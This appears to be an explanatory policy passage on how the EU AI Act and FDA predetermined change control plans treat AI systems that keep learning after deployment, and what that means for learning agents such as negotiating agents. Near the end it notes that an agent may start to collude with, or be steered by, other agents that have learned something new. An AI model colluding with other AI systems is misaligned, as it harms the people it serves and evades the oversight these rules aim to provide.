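The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". However, its rules on learning apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Most coding assistants and shopping agents fall outside that category.

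Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and another after any "substantial modification". According to the copy of the article at myctrl.tools, changes caused by learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

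It is unclear how broadly this exception applies. It covers only changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider has determined in advance. If a system adjusts only one alarm threshold, its provider can list every value the threshold might take. For a general agent, the provider can describe the update rule but cannot list the policies it will produce, and the description alone may well not be enough.

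Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. The systems must also be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article does not require providers to test them against agents that learn.

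These duties are not yet in force. They would have applied to many systems from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the regulation's changes in the text of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

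The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. FDA officials said in a January 2025 webinar that the plan is optional. If a change is in the approved plan, follows its methods and meets its performance criteria, the manufacturer can make the change without a new submission. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to determine whether the change needs a new submission, and in most cases it will.

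Predetermined change control plans for medical devices can include changes that software makes automatically, often called continuous learning, according to JD Supra's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Devices*. Manufacturers should also state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients, according to Healthcare Dive. Agent developers could usefully disclose whether all copies of an agent will change in the same way, since this determines whether a test of one copy applies to the others.

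A change control plan works much like a legally binding drift bound, and it avoids comparing each version only with the previous one. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device based on its similarity to an existing one must compare the new device with the existing device as the FDA originally cleared it, before any changes under the plan.

A plan for a negotiating agent could set a minimum score with unfamiliar partners, a maximum gain for an opponent that tries to steer it, and a requirement to revert to the last approved version if the agent fails either test. These criteria would be harder to choose than those for a medical device, because a warning of a patient's decline is either right or wrong, while cooperating can be the best move with one partner and a serious mistake with another.

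Both sets of rules also tie a new review to changes in the product itself. But an unchanged agent can start to lose money or collude because the agents around it have learned something new. Article 72 of the AI Act partly covers this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems.
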